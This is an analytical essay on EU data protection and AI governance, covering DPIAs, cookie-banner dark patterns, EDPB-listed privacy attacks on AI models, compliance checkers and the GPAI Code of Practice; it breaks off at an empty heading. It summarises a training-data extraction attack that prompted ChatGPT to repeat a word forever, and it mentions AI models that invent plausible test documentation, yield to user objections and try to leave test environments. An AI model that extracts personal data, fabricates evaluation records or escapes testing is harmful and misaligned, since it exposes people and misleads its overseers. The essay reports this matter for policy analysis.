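Unlike the makers of AI medical devices, organisations that handle personal data in Europe have little choice about assessing risks. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has required them to assess any risky use of that data before they begin. Most regulators' guidance on this duty describes a process and lets the organisation decide what to examine. But in December 2024 regulators also named technical attacks that AI developers could try on their own models.

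### Nine warning signs

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written study of how a planned use of personal data could affect the people it describes. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when the use is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe its plan, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. It can choose its own method and doesn't have to publish the result. Regulators can fine a company that skips a required assessment up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

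The law gives only three examples of high risk. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection regulators, added detail in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), usually known as WP248. It told organisations to look for nine criteria:

- evaluating or scoring people
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- systematic monitoring
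- sensitive or highly personal data
- data processing on a large scale
- matching or combining datasets
- data about vulnerable people, including children and employees
- innovative uses of technology
- processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service

A plan that meets two of these criteria usually needs an assessment. A hospital's use of patient records meets three, while an online shop that advertises vintage car parts to people who have looked at them meets one. A developer that trains a chatbot on text from across the web would meet at least two, because it uses new technology on a very large scale.

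The Article 29 Working Party left room for judgement. Meeting one criterion can be enough to require an assessment, but an organisation that meets two can still decide against it if it records its reasons. The Working Party advises organisations to do an assessment when they are in doubt.

### What organisations wrote

Outsiders rarely see a finished DPIA. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which only 7% of the 29 respondents said that their organisation published the results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions under a parallel law with a very similar duty, has had more access. When the EDPS (2020) surveyed these institutions, the 40 that replied sent in 17 complete assessments between them, ranging from five to 55 pages.

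Several of the assessments concerned security cameras at buildings on likely routes of political demonstrations. Cameras can discourage people from protesting, and the EDPS, which regulates these public institutions, had warned about this effect on freedom of assembly in two guidance documents. Almost all the assessments failed to mention it, although some identified demonstrators as a possible security risk. One data protection officer, the person who advises an organisation on the law, told the EDPS that colleagues justified their plans by business needs and rarely considered the point of view of the people affected.

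The institutions also treated the criteria as a score with a pass mark rather than a rule of thumb, as happened with the four-fifths rule in American hiring. One reported that all its records had "scored 0 or 1 point". Another, which was tracking staff health during the COVID-19 pandemic, ticked only the box for sensitive data. It answered "no" on vulnerable people, even though WP248 counts employees as vulnerable and the records also covered symptoms in their households, which could include children. A second tick would usually have called for a full assessment.

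The survey came just over a year after the institutions' new law took effect, so some of this may have been inexperience. The EDPS surveyed institutions again in 2024, partly because they had seldom consulted it before starting a project (García Sánchez, 2024, *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*). They must consult it when an assessment leaves a high risk that they cannot reduce. Few consultations could mean that institutions handle risks well, or that they rarely rate their own projects as high-risk.

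More recent evidence from outside the EU institutions is similar, though it comes from small groups. Among Hansen and colleagues' respondents, 86% used a checklist to decide whether they needed a DPIA and 90% used a text template to write it. Only 38% used threat modelling, a structured search for ways somebody could misuse or expose data, to identify risks, and only 17% had a representative of the people affected on the team. More than half named lack of time as one of their main difficulties, yet 58% rated their results good or very good. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so the average organisation may well do worse.

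*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) draws on interviews with 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries. Of the 24 who discussed how thorough assessments were, half had used or seen a lightweight version, which some compared to box-ticking. Several said that teams did the assessment as an afterthought, when the product was already hard to change. An American privacy engineer who had done more than 300 assessments preferred threat modelling, because the assessments "don't necessarily get to the real problem".

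This doesn't show that the paperwork replaced better work. Before the GDPR, many organisations did no assessment at all, and those that did had no standard way of doing it. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten, 2023), which compares focus groups of privacy professionals held four months before the law took effect with others held in November 2019. Participants in the later groups thought awareness had improved, but they found manuals and templates useful mainly for demonstrating compliance. The first groups had raised the idea that an assessment should be a process rather than a template, and the later groups did not. The later groups had only ten people, some of whom had also attended the first, so this difference may be chance.

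It is harder still to tell whether DPIAs make people safer. Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, found only four quantitative studies of how such assessments work in practice, and much of the wider research is contradictory. The GDPR clearly led organisations to assess more projects, so guidance did widen coverage, but the quality of the extra assessments is much more doubtful.

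### Whether vague duties help privacy officers

Ari Waldman thinks much of privacy compliance is symbolic. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products, attended product demonstrations, and studied the industry's webinars, blogs and other literature. He concluded that companies and regulators were mistaking training courses, audits and paper trails for real protection, much as Edelman had found in employment law. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) reports that he says the same of impact assessments.

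According to Waldman, vague and clear duties fail in different ways. Compliance staff decide what a vague duty means, and they tend to define it as reducing the company's legal risk. Clear duties often concern procedure, so a company can satisfy them by producing records. Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. This kind of research is good at showing how a privacy programme loses its substance as it passes from lawyers to engineers, but it can't establish what share of companies this happens in.

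The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan took a more favorable view of vague duties. In research published in 2011, they interviewed nine leading corporate privacy officers in the United States, where the main privacy regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, enforces a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices rather than a detailed code. The officers said the resulting uncertainty strengthened their position. Because no checklist would reliably satisfy the regulator, they had to work out what customers would expect, and senior managers had a reason to listen to them.

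*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) extended the project with interviews and questionnaires in European countries. Bamberger and Mulligan eventually concluded that privacy officers had more influence in Germany and the United States than in France and Spain, where more of the job was meeting formal requirements. All this research came before the GDPR.

The researchers disagree partly because they talked to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan's nine privacy officers were leaders in their field describing their own influence. Waldman also talked to engineers, and in an earlier study he had found that engineers built a narrow idea of privacy into their products. Both accounts could be true of the same company if its privacy officer advises the chief executive while its engineers receive a short list of requirements.

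The two sides also differ on how companies use the freedom that an open-ended duty leaves them. Such a duty probably helps an ambitious privacy officer when the regulator is active and the company fears embarrassment. Without that pressure, it lets a reluctant company do little. Article 55 of the AI Act also sets a broad duty, to assess systemic risks, so it could have either effect.

### Consent pop-ups

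Cookie banners show the gap between form and substance more directly, because anyone can inspect them. Websites generally need visitors' consent to track them, and the GDPR requires that consent to be informed and freely given. The Working Party published guidelines on consent before the law took effect.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 British websites that used consent pop-ups from the five most popular suppliers. They checked for three minimum conditions: visitors had to give consent by a clear action, rejecting tracking had to be as easy as accepting it, and optional boxes could not be ticked in advance. Every site had installed a product for obtaining consent, but only 11.8% had set it up to meet all three conditions.

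They also tested the effect of the design in an experiment with 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. A company could therefore record many more consents, and look more compliant, by making refusal harder.

Consent notices on news sites were no better. In *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues checked 300 of them by hand for dark patterns, which are designs that steer or trick people into a choice. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), 297 of the 300 had at least one. Soe and colleagues had to judge what counted as a dark pattern, so this figure is less exact than it looks.

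Regulators responded with more specific guidance and then with fines. In 2020 the French authority, CNIL, told websites that refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them. At the end of 2021 it fined Google €150 million. As *Cookiescanner* (2023) explains, visitors could see the option to refuse only after clicking past the first layer of the notice. Google announced a "reject all" button for its European users the following April. By January 2023 most EU data protection authorities agreed that a banner with an "accept" button but no way to refuse on the same layer broke the law.

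Enforcement worked on the missing reject button partly because the fault was easy to describe, officials could check for it in an ordinary browser, and it was expensive to keep leaving the button out. But a banner with two equal buttons can still leave people with little idea of what they are agreeing to, which is much harder to inspect. AI safety tests are also harder to check than a missing button, because an official usually can't tell from the product whether the developer ran them.

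### When an AI model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so an AI developer has a lot to gain from showing that its model contains no personal data. Whether a model contains any is a difficult technical question. A language model stores numbers rather than documents, and in July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that such models do not store personal data. But some models can recite passages from their training text, including names and addresses.

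The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, for a common answer. The Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that regulators should decide case by case. Under its standard, as summarised in Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is anonymous if it is "very unlikely" that anyone could directly or indirectly identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their data by querying it. According to PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models*, regulators should consider accidental leaks to ordinary users as well as deliberate attacks.

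The EDPB listed attacks that a developer could test for, including these:

| Attack | What the attacker tries to do |
|---|---|
| Membership inference | Work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, for instance because the model finds a text about them unusually predictable |
| Attribute inference | Use the model to deduce an unknown fact about someone in the training set, such as an illness |
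| Model inversion | Work backwards from the model's outputs to the kind of data behind them, such as a recognisable face |
| Reconstruction | Rebuild actual records from the training data |
| Regurgitation | Get the model to repeat its training text word for word, which can also happen by accident |

This is much closer to a test plan than anything in WP248. The Board also cautioned that withstanding well-known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. A developer therefore can't prove anonymity just by working through the table, and regulators should also look at how the developer chose its training data and what it did to limit memorisation.

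However, a developer needs this evidence only if it claims that its model is anonymous. It can instead accept that the GDPR applies and argue that it has a legitimate interest in using the data, which the Board also discusses. Developers still have a strong reason to claim anonymity. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, unlawful training on personal data should not make later use of a model unlawful if the company has since made the model anonymous and the later use involves no personal data. The Board left DPIAs outside the scope of the opinion, so it did not tell developers to include these attacks in their impact assessments.

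### Whether the tests measure the risk

At least one large developer, Google, reports testing for regurgitation. Its March 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, a family of models that anyone can download, describes giving the models 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training document and checking whether they continued with the next 50. The Gemma 3 models did this much less often than earlier models, and Google found no personal information in the memorised text. But Google had used the same method for Gemma 2 in mid-2024, before the EDPB issued its opinion, so the research came before the guidance, as it did with Google's manipulation test.

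A good result on such a test can lead a developer to think its model is much safer than it is. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT seemed to reveal very little training data under the usual attacks. But when they told it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped and began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 passages, some of which contained personal details.

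Membership inference has a different weakness in that researchers struggle to measure it on large language models at all. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several attacks and found that most barely did better than guessing. Some earlier attacks did well because the training texts were older than the texts used for comparison, so the attacks could separate the two by date and topic without detecting what the model had memorised.

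A score close to guessing can also hide a serious risk to a few people, because it is an average. Suppose a tester runs an attack on 1,000 people whose data was in the training set and 1,000 whose data was not. The attack identifies ten of the first group with certainty and guesses at random for the other 1,990. It will get about 1,005 of the 2,000 right, an accuracy of 50.25%. Yet if the training set covered a million people and the attack worked equally well on all of them, it could expose 10,000. A regulator would learn more from the number of people the attack identifies with few false alarms than from its average accuracy.

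CNIL has started to turn the EDPB's general standard into methods companies can use. In July 2025 it published recommendations on how to decide whether the GDPR applies to a model, which include attacking the model to try to re-identify people. Companies have few standard tools for privacy tests, so CNIL is also working with French research and cybersecurity bodies on a shared software library. So the EDPB named the attacks in its opinion before most developers could test for them practically and reliably. A company that wants to comply may well choose whichever test is easiest to run.

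### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The rules behind both kinds of guidance may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital law. The part on the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part on the GDPR is still under negotiation. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

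The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. This matters for the opinion on AI models because a narrower definition would let more developers treat their models as anonymous without much testing. The position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises it for weakening data protection.

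The reform could also change how organisations write impact assessments. Under the proposal, the EDPB would draw up a common DPIA template and methodology, and the Commission would adopt them by a legal act. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* warns companies that the template may then become mandatory.

The Board has already published a draft, with an explanatory document, *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026). It asks organisations to mark each safeguard as planned, partly implemented or implemented, and to choose the last only if the safeguard is operating "not just on paper" and there is evidence that it works. This would bring the form closer to a record of testing. But organisations could still choose how to assess risk, so an AI developer could complete every field without trying any of the attacks in the Board's opinion.

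## Do handbooks, templates and compliance tools narrow guidance further?

The EDPB wrote its own template, but companies also work from documents and tools from law firms, software makers and nonprofits. These intermediaries have to leave out some of the regulator's text. They can also add to it, for instance by making a penalty sound more likely than it is.

### How personnel journals exaggerated a legal threat

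American employers can generally fire people without giving a reason, but courts in some states began to make an exception when a company had implied, in a handbook or through a manager's statements, that it would dismiss people only for a good reason. A fired employee could then sue for breach of an implied contract.

Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, used published court cases in six states to estimate the risk that implied-contract claims posed to employers, then analysed how articles in personnel and law journals described that risk. Roehling and Wright (2003), in *Organizationally Sensible vs. Legal-Centric Approaches to Employment Decisions With Legal Implications*, report the study's main figures. Employees won 78% of the implied-contract cases described in the personnel journals, but only 15% of those in the courts of California and Michigan,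 two states considered "very receptive" to such claims.

Editors could have produced some of this gap without meaning to mislead anyone, because cases employers lose make better articles. The 15% may also understate employers' risk, since published cases leave out settlements, which cost employers money too. Even so, a personnel manager who relied on the journals would have thought employees won about five times as often as they did.

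Edelman and colleagues thought that self-interest played a part. Estlund's *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?* (2002) explains their argument that personnel professionals become more important to a company when its managers fear lawsuits. Many employers responded by adding disclaimers to their handbooks and setting up internal hearings for people they had dismissed. Employers typically let employees argue their case at these hearings without promising to fire people only for a good reason. Estlund also mentions the opposite reading, that employers judged the threat correctly and their precautions kept lawsuits down. A low number of lawsuits is consistent with both explanations.

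If lawyers and consultants exaggerate the AI Act's penalties in the same way, they increase the reward for listed work in the multitask model, which further reduces unlisted testing if the two compete. But exaggeration can also help testers. An anxious lawyer might treat the Code's recommended twenty business days of evaluator access as compulsory, which would give evaluators more time to look for surprises.

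Legal caution does more harm when it discourages a company from looking for problems at all. Roehling and Wright describe employers that avoided collecting data on racial or gender problems in case somebody later used it against them in court. Open-ended testing carries a similar legal risk, because it can leave a written record of a danger the company then failed to fix. Signatories have a good answer to a lawyer who raises this, since Measure 3.2 of the Code calls for open-ended testing. Companies that haven't signed the Code may find it harder to overrule the lawyer. According to Roehling and Wright, lawyers have more to lose from approving something that ends in a lawsuit than from being too cautious, and most clients can't tell when advice is too cautious.

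### What happens to the Code in a summary

Law firms' public summaries of the Code offer a small illustration of how easily documents and deadlines are passed on. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a "user-friendly" form for model documentation, and Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* says the Code strongly emphasizes clear record-keeping. Both passages are about the Code's Transparency chapter, which is largely about documentation anyway. On the Safety and Security chapter, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that a model report must reach the AI Office before release, and gives incident deadlines of two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

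Testing requirements are harder to summarize. Mondaq's *Another EU AI Act Milestone*, which summarizes the same chapter, says that providers should conduct "structured evaluations" and engage with independent evaluators. Both statements are fair, but a team could satisfy the first, as worded, by running a benchmark in an afternoon, and the second omits the Code's exemption for models that are similarly safe or safer than an earlier one. A developer relying on this summary might therefore test too little or engage independent evaluators unnecessarily.

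These few passages can't show how the legal profession describes the Code. Law firms also write such pages for managers who want to know whether the rules affect them, and would presumably give a paying client much more detail. The risk is that a company relies on the free page as its source.

Other writers have overstated the Code's legal force. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic paper, describes compliance with the Code as providing "a presumption of conformity" with the Act, though it otherwise treats the Code as voluntary and open to alternatives. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) correctly states that the presumption applies only to harmonised standards and that the Code "cannot discharge a duty".

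This mistake could narrow testing, because a compliance officer who believes that the AI Office must presume a signatory compliant has little reason to look for systemic risks that the Code doesn't specify. Exaggerating the safety of following a document encourages a company to stick to it, just as the personnel journals did by exaggerating the danger of being sued. The practical effect may be small, given the Commission's stated focus on adherence to the Code.

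The official Code exists only in English. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* offers AI-generated translations, with a request that readers report mistakes. A team that works in another language may therefore plan its tests from a text that no official has checked.

### Compliance checkers

A compliance checker is an online tool that uses a description of an AI system to identify which parts of the AI Act apply to it. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 checkers and selected 12, partly for their popularity. Of the 12, eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as benchmark results or documentation. The European Commission runs one of the questionnaires. Another, from a nonprofit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

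Tao and colleagues checked which of 18 articles of the Act each tool covered.

| Subject of the article | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices; whether a system is high-risk | 10 each |
| Transparency duties; whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk | 9 each |
| Duties of all providers of general-purpose models | 7 |
| Duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 6 |
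| Risk management; data governance; technical documentation; information for deployers; human oversight | 5 each |
| Record-keeping; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 each |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment; registration | 3 each |

A company can use most of the tools to find out which category its system belongs to, but far fewer cover what the company must then do. None of the six questionnaires that choose each question based on earlier answers covered any of the articles on risk management, data, human oversight or accuracy. The maker of CV-screening software could therefore learn from one of them that its product is high-risk, but find nothing about how to test it.

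Even these figures somewhat overstate the tools' coverage, because a tool can count as covering an article when it does little more than mention it. The two chatbots appear to have broad coverage partly because they can discuss almost any article if a user asks. But some makers promise only to classify a system, and it would be unfair to fault them for not doing more.

To examine the advice itself, Tao and colleagues invented six cases, including CV-screening software, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter. They entered each case into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge, meaning a word or phrase that makes a statement uncertain or conditional. The figure was between 13% and 23% in the collections of scientific writing they cite for comparison.

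The gap may overstate the problem, because legal advice often has to be conditional. A duty may depend on who sells the system or where people use it, and the software that counted hedges could not tell necessary ones from evasive ones. Short reports also distort the measure. The tool with the highest rate, 92%, produced reports that averaged only 46 words, or about three sentences. The more useful criticism is that the reports often did not identify which missing fact caused the uncertainty or explain how the answer would change once the user supplied it.

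The reports also gave few practical instructions. Tao and colleagues found 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", but 168 did not tell the user to do anything specific. Most of the 168 stated a legal duty, such as following the transparency rules, without explaining how to meet it. An engineer would need to know a good deal more about the law or about testing to turn such a sentence into a test.

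A wrong answer early on can also remove whole categories of testing. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as banned when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a company hoping for a lighter category could object in the same way.

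### Turning a legal principle into a score

COMPL-AI, one of the 12 tools, relies on tests of the model rather than a user's description. The academics who built it linked principles in the AI Act to requirements that benchmarks can measure. A developer runs the benchmarks on a model, and COMPL-AI uses the results to calculate a score for each requirement. For example, it scores resilience to cyberattacks, which it connects to Articles 15 and 55.

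This is better evidence than a questionnaire can provide. Two other tools also produce compliance scores, but Tao and colleagues point out that such scores may come from users' own answers or from comparing documents with the law. A manager who sees a score of 80% from each of three tools could easily assume that all three had run tests.

A COMPL-AI score covers only part of a legal duty. A benchmark can show how a model responds to hostile prompts, but a company's security duties under the Code also include preventing theft of the model, which no set of prompts can measure. The tool also doesn't cover record-keeping or determine whether a system is banned or high-risk, and the Act doesn't set a passing score.

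The larger omission is risks that have no good benchmark. *Bench-2-CoP* found hardly any public benchmark questions relevant to loss of control, so a tool built from public benchmarks will report little about it. A list of scores also has no obvious place for unexpected discoveries from open-ended testing. If managers judge a safety team by its COMPL-AI results, they give the team a reason to improve its scores but not to look for behaviour that the benchmarks miss. COMPL-AI's developers are not responsible for how managers use the scores, and because the tool is open source, anyone can see how it calculates them.

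### When the documentation is the evidence

According to *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), an assessor judging whether a system complies can use source code, staff interviews and other material. But the paper quotes earlier research in which assessors called technical documentation "the most important factor", and its own interviews with compliance experts supported this. A company therefore has a strong incentive to describe its listed tests well, and less incentive to spend time on a test whose results would not fit into the documentation.

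Marino and colleagues tested whether language models could do the assessor's job. Companies publish almost no technical documents, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems used for purposes such as exam monitoring and credit scoring. They told it to make about a third of the excerpts comply with the Act. Three legal experts then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how plausible it was and how likely the system was to comply.

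The experts' median rating for plausibility was 4, and 111 of their 360 ratings for compliance were a 5. Marino and colleagues had asked them to judge the text, and the systems it described did not exist, so nobody had tested them. A small, cheap language model could write documentation that specialists considered realistic and, in many cases, very probably compliant. An assessor who reads only the documentation cannot reliably tell whether a company ran its tests or had a model make them up.

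The AI assessors did well when judged by how closely they agreed with human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Some models were too generous, such as o3-mini, which rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Newer models would probably do better, but even a perfect reader would know only what the company had written. The experts also disagreed among themselves at times, and gave one excerpt about credit scoring a 1 and two 5s.

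### A free template and a detailed checklist

METR's example of a safety framework shows that an intermediary can preserve the broader parts of guidance. The sample text commits a developer to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and to safety margins that reflect uncertainty. The developer would also consider risks such as concentration of power and harm to animals before choosing which ones to analyse. A bracketed note adds that the framework should cover every risk the developer selects, not just the four specified in the Code. A company that copied this text and kept its commitments would test more widely than one that tested only for the four specified risks.

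The template's specific thresholds are narrower. A model reaches the cyber offence tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The CBRN tier covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR leaves out radiological weapons because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to get. These choices are reasonable, but a company that copied them would be replacing its own judgement with METR's.

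METR warns on the first page that the example does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. It also cautions, in bracketed notes beside the sample text, that the safeguards may not be sufficient for the tiers they accompany and that the descriptions don't always explain how to measure a tier. A company would naturally delete these notes before publishing its own version, so its readers would see the thresholds without METR's doubts about them.

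It is hard to tell whether any company has copied the template. METR released it into the public domain, so nobody has to credit it, and similar wording is weak evidence of copying because METR and the companies were all drawing on the Code. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives a reason similar to the template's for leaving nuclear weapons out of its upper CBRN tiers, but OpenAI could easily have arrived at that reason without METR.

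The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released on 28 October, concerns Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who manages systemic risk within a company. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also provides recommendations and a detailed checklist based on this analysis.

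Measure 8.1 suits a checklist well because an official can easily check whether a company has assigned a responsibility. Measures 8.2 and 8.3 suit one less well. Measure 8.2 requires the people responsible to have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy attitude to risk. The report recommends priorities for both but has a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

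Measure 8.2 probably matters more for unlisted testing, because a company can complete a checklist about responsibilities without hiring another tester or buying more computing power. Naming a risk owner may still help a little, since a manager who will be blamed for a missed risk has a personal reason to ask for a larger budget.

### Companies without lawyers

There is a good case for simplified tools, because many of their users would otherwise do nothing. Tao and colleagues note that small companies and individual developers often lack the legal knowledge to interpret the Act. Professional help is expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that some compliance assessments take up to two and a half days, cost €7,500 per system, and can account for up to 17% of an AI project's cost. If a free questionnaire correctly identifies a two-person company's hiring software as high-risk, the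 company has learned something important.

Such a company probably had no open-ended testing for the questionnaire to displace. A careful reading of the statute would be better, but the company was unlikely to pay for one. The same tool could do harm at a slightly larger company that was about to hire a specialist but decided against it after a reassuring report. Tao and colleagues call this danger "a false sense of compliance" and advise companies to use the checkers only for initial orientation. They tested the tools but didn't follow the people who use them, so it remains unknown which kind of company is more common.

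This defence doesn't extend to the largest developers, which have their own lawyers and don't need a free checker to find out whether Article 55 applies. For most users of the checkers, the rules on high-risk systems matter more than Article 55. Those rules begin to apply in December 2027, which gives the checkers' makers time to add the articles on risk management and accuracy that most of them left out.

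## Can guidance be written and enforced so that developers test beyond it?

A regulator that wants developers to test beyond its list has several options, some of which conflict. It could keep adding risks to the list, or replace the list with a broad duty and judge each company's testing afterwards. It could require companies to look for risks nobody has named, or give outsiders enough access to look for them. It could let companies write their own commitments and punish companies that break them. The Code combines several of these options.

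### Deciding in advance or afterwards

A law can forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, or it can forbid driving at an excessive speed. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or agency settles the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what somebody did.

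Kaplow argued that rules usually take more work to write than standards, because lawmakers have to study the subject first. Standards take more work to use, because everyone who must obey one, and whoever judges them, has to work out what it requires. A rule is therefore more efficient for conduct that comes up often. It is also more likely to affect behaviour, since people can easily find out what it requires before they act.

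When a technology changes quickly, a precise rule is more likely to become obsolete before it saves as much work as it took to write. Suppose regulators need 600 working days to write a precise test for cyber offence, while working out what a vague standard requires takes 50 days per model. The precise test breaks even after twelve models. If new techniques make it obsolete after eight, the vague standard would have taken 200 fewer days. This favours vague standards for the choice of test, but not for everything in guidance. A five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, doesn't go out of date when models improve.

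Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from the choice between rules and standards. A list of fifty risks is a detailed rule, and "test for anything dangerous" is a simple standard. The Code is long and detailed, but many of its measures are standards that depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate".

A standard has little definite content until somebody with authority applies it. By early December 2026, the AI Office had not announced any decision on whether a company's testing was good enough, so for now the companies mostly decide what the standard means. The Code's glossary makes this easier. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as whatever methods providers of these models accept as the best at the time, and a measure can be "appropriate" by following best practice. Edelman saw something similar in employment law, where employers' own idea of compliance became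 the legal one.

The drafters tried to limit this. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and they recognise that following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. If the AI Office noticed a company using a loophole in the wording, the company would therefore have a weak defence.

### Looking for risks that nobody has named

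Measure 2.1 is the Code's main safeguard against treating the four specified risks as a complete list. It requires a signatory to list other risks its model could pose, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. The signatory must consider what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses.

A company could do all this at a desk. It might list twenty possible risks, dismiss sixteen in two sentences each, and test only for the four it was already required to test for. Its report to the AI Office must describe how it identified risks, so an official could object, but would need some independent reason to think a dismissed risk was serious.

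The most promising part of Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take into account relevant information that the AI Office or its Scientific Panel of independent experts sends them or publishes. If the Office published a warning about models that reinforce users' delusions, every signatory would have to consider it when next compiling its list. The Office can thus broaden what signatories consider without waiting for a review of the Code, though a company could still consider the warning and decide not to test.

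Measure 3.2 calls for open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". It sets no minimum time or number of testers. An afternoon of unscripted conversation with the model would arguably fit the wording, although the same measure also calls for evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art.

A larger gap is that the Code doesn't clearly require anyone to explore a model without a named risk in mind, which is the kind of testing that people who fear guidance will narrow testing most want to protect. Signatories do open-ended testing as part of analysing a risk they have already identified, to understand that risk better. A tester exploring cyber offence might find something unrelated, and Measure 2.1 would then bring the discovery into the next list of risks.

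The AI Office could strengthen Measure 3.2 without prescribing tests by asking developers for a short record of each exploratory testing session. The record could follow the one the FDA describes for factory software, but also include the hours spent. Sessions that found nothing would then count as work, and the AI Office could see whether the hours fell from one model to the next.

The Code's "state of the art" clauses cover a signatory's framework and its methods for modelling and estimating risk, as well as its evaluations. A signatory should also update its report on a model if better evaluation methods give it reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The weakness is that each company picks the method it considers state-of-the-art and has to explain its choice only if the AI Office asks. For a risk with few good tests, such as manipulation, the best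 available test may also be poor.

### Outsiders and raw results

After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. They also may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. Training on the tests would make them useless for checking later models.

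These protections partly answer Campos's worry that evaluators are too dependent on developers to criticise them. They don't settle how many evaluators are enough, and the company still chooses them. It could pick two small groups that both specialise in biology and learn nothing about how its model behaves as an agent. But it must publish its selection criteria and explain its choice of any evaluators it uses before release. The AI Office has also held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

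Measure 7.3 lets the AI Office see some of the test evidence behind a company's summary. For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also include any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk, and the Office can ask for many more samples.

Five samples are enough to see whether a test resembles its description, but far too few to find rare behaviour. If a model tries to leave its test environment in 1% of runs, the chance that five random samples include such a run is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 300 samples, the chance is about 95%. So the five samples become a formality if nobody at the AI Office reads them or asks for more.

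Samples of raw results make it riskier for a company to invent a test. A language model can write a plausible account of an evaluation that never happened, as Marino and colleagues showed with fictional systems, but a company that fabricated raw results for a regulator would be doing something much worse than describing its work generously. The samples still can't reveal a risk the company never tested for.

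### Lighter treatment for similar models

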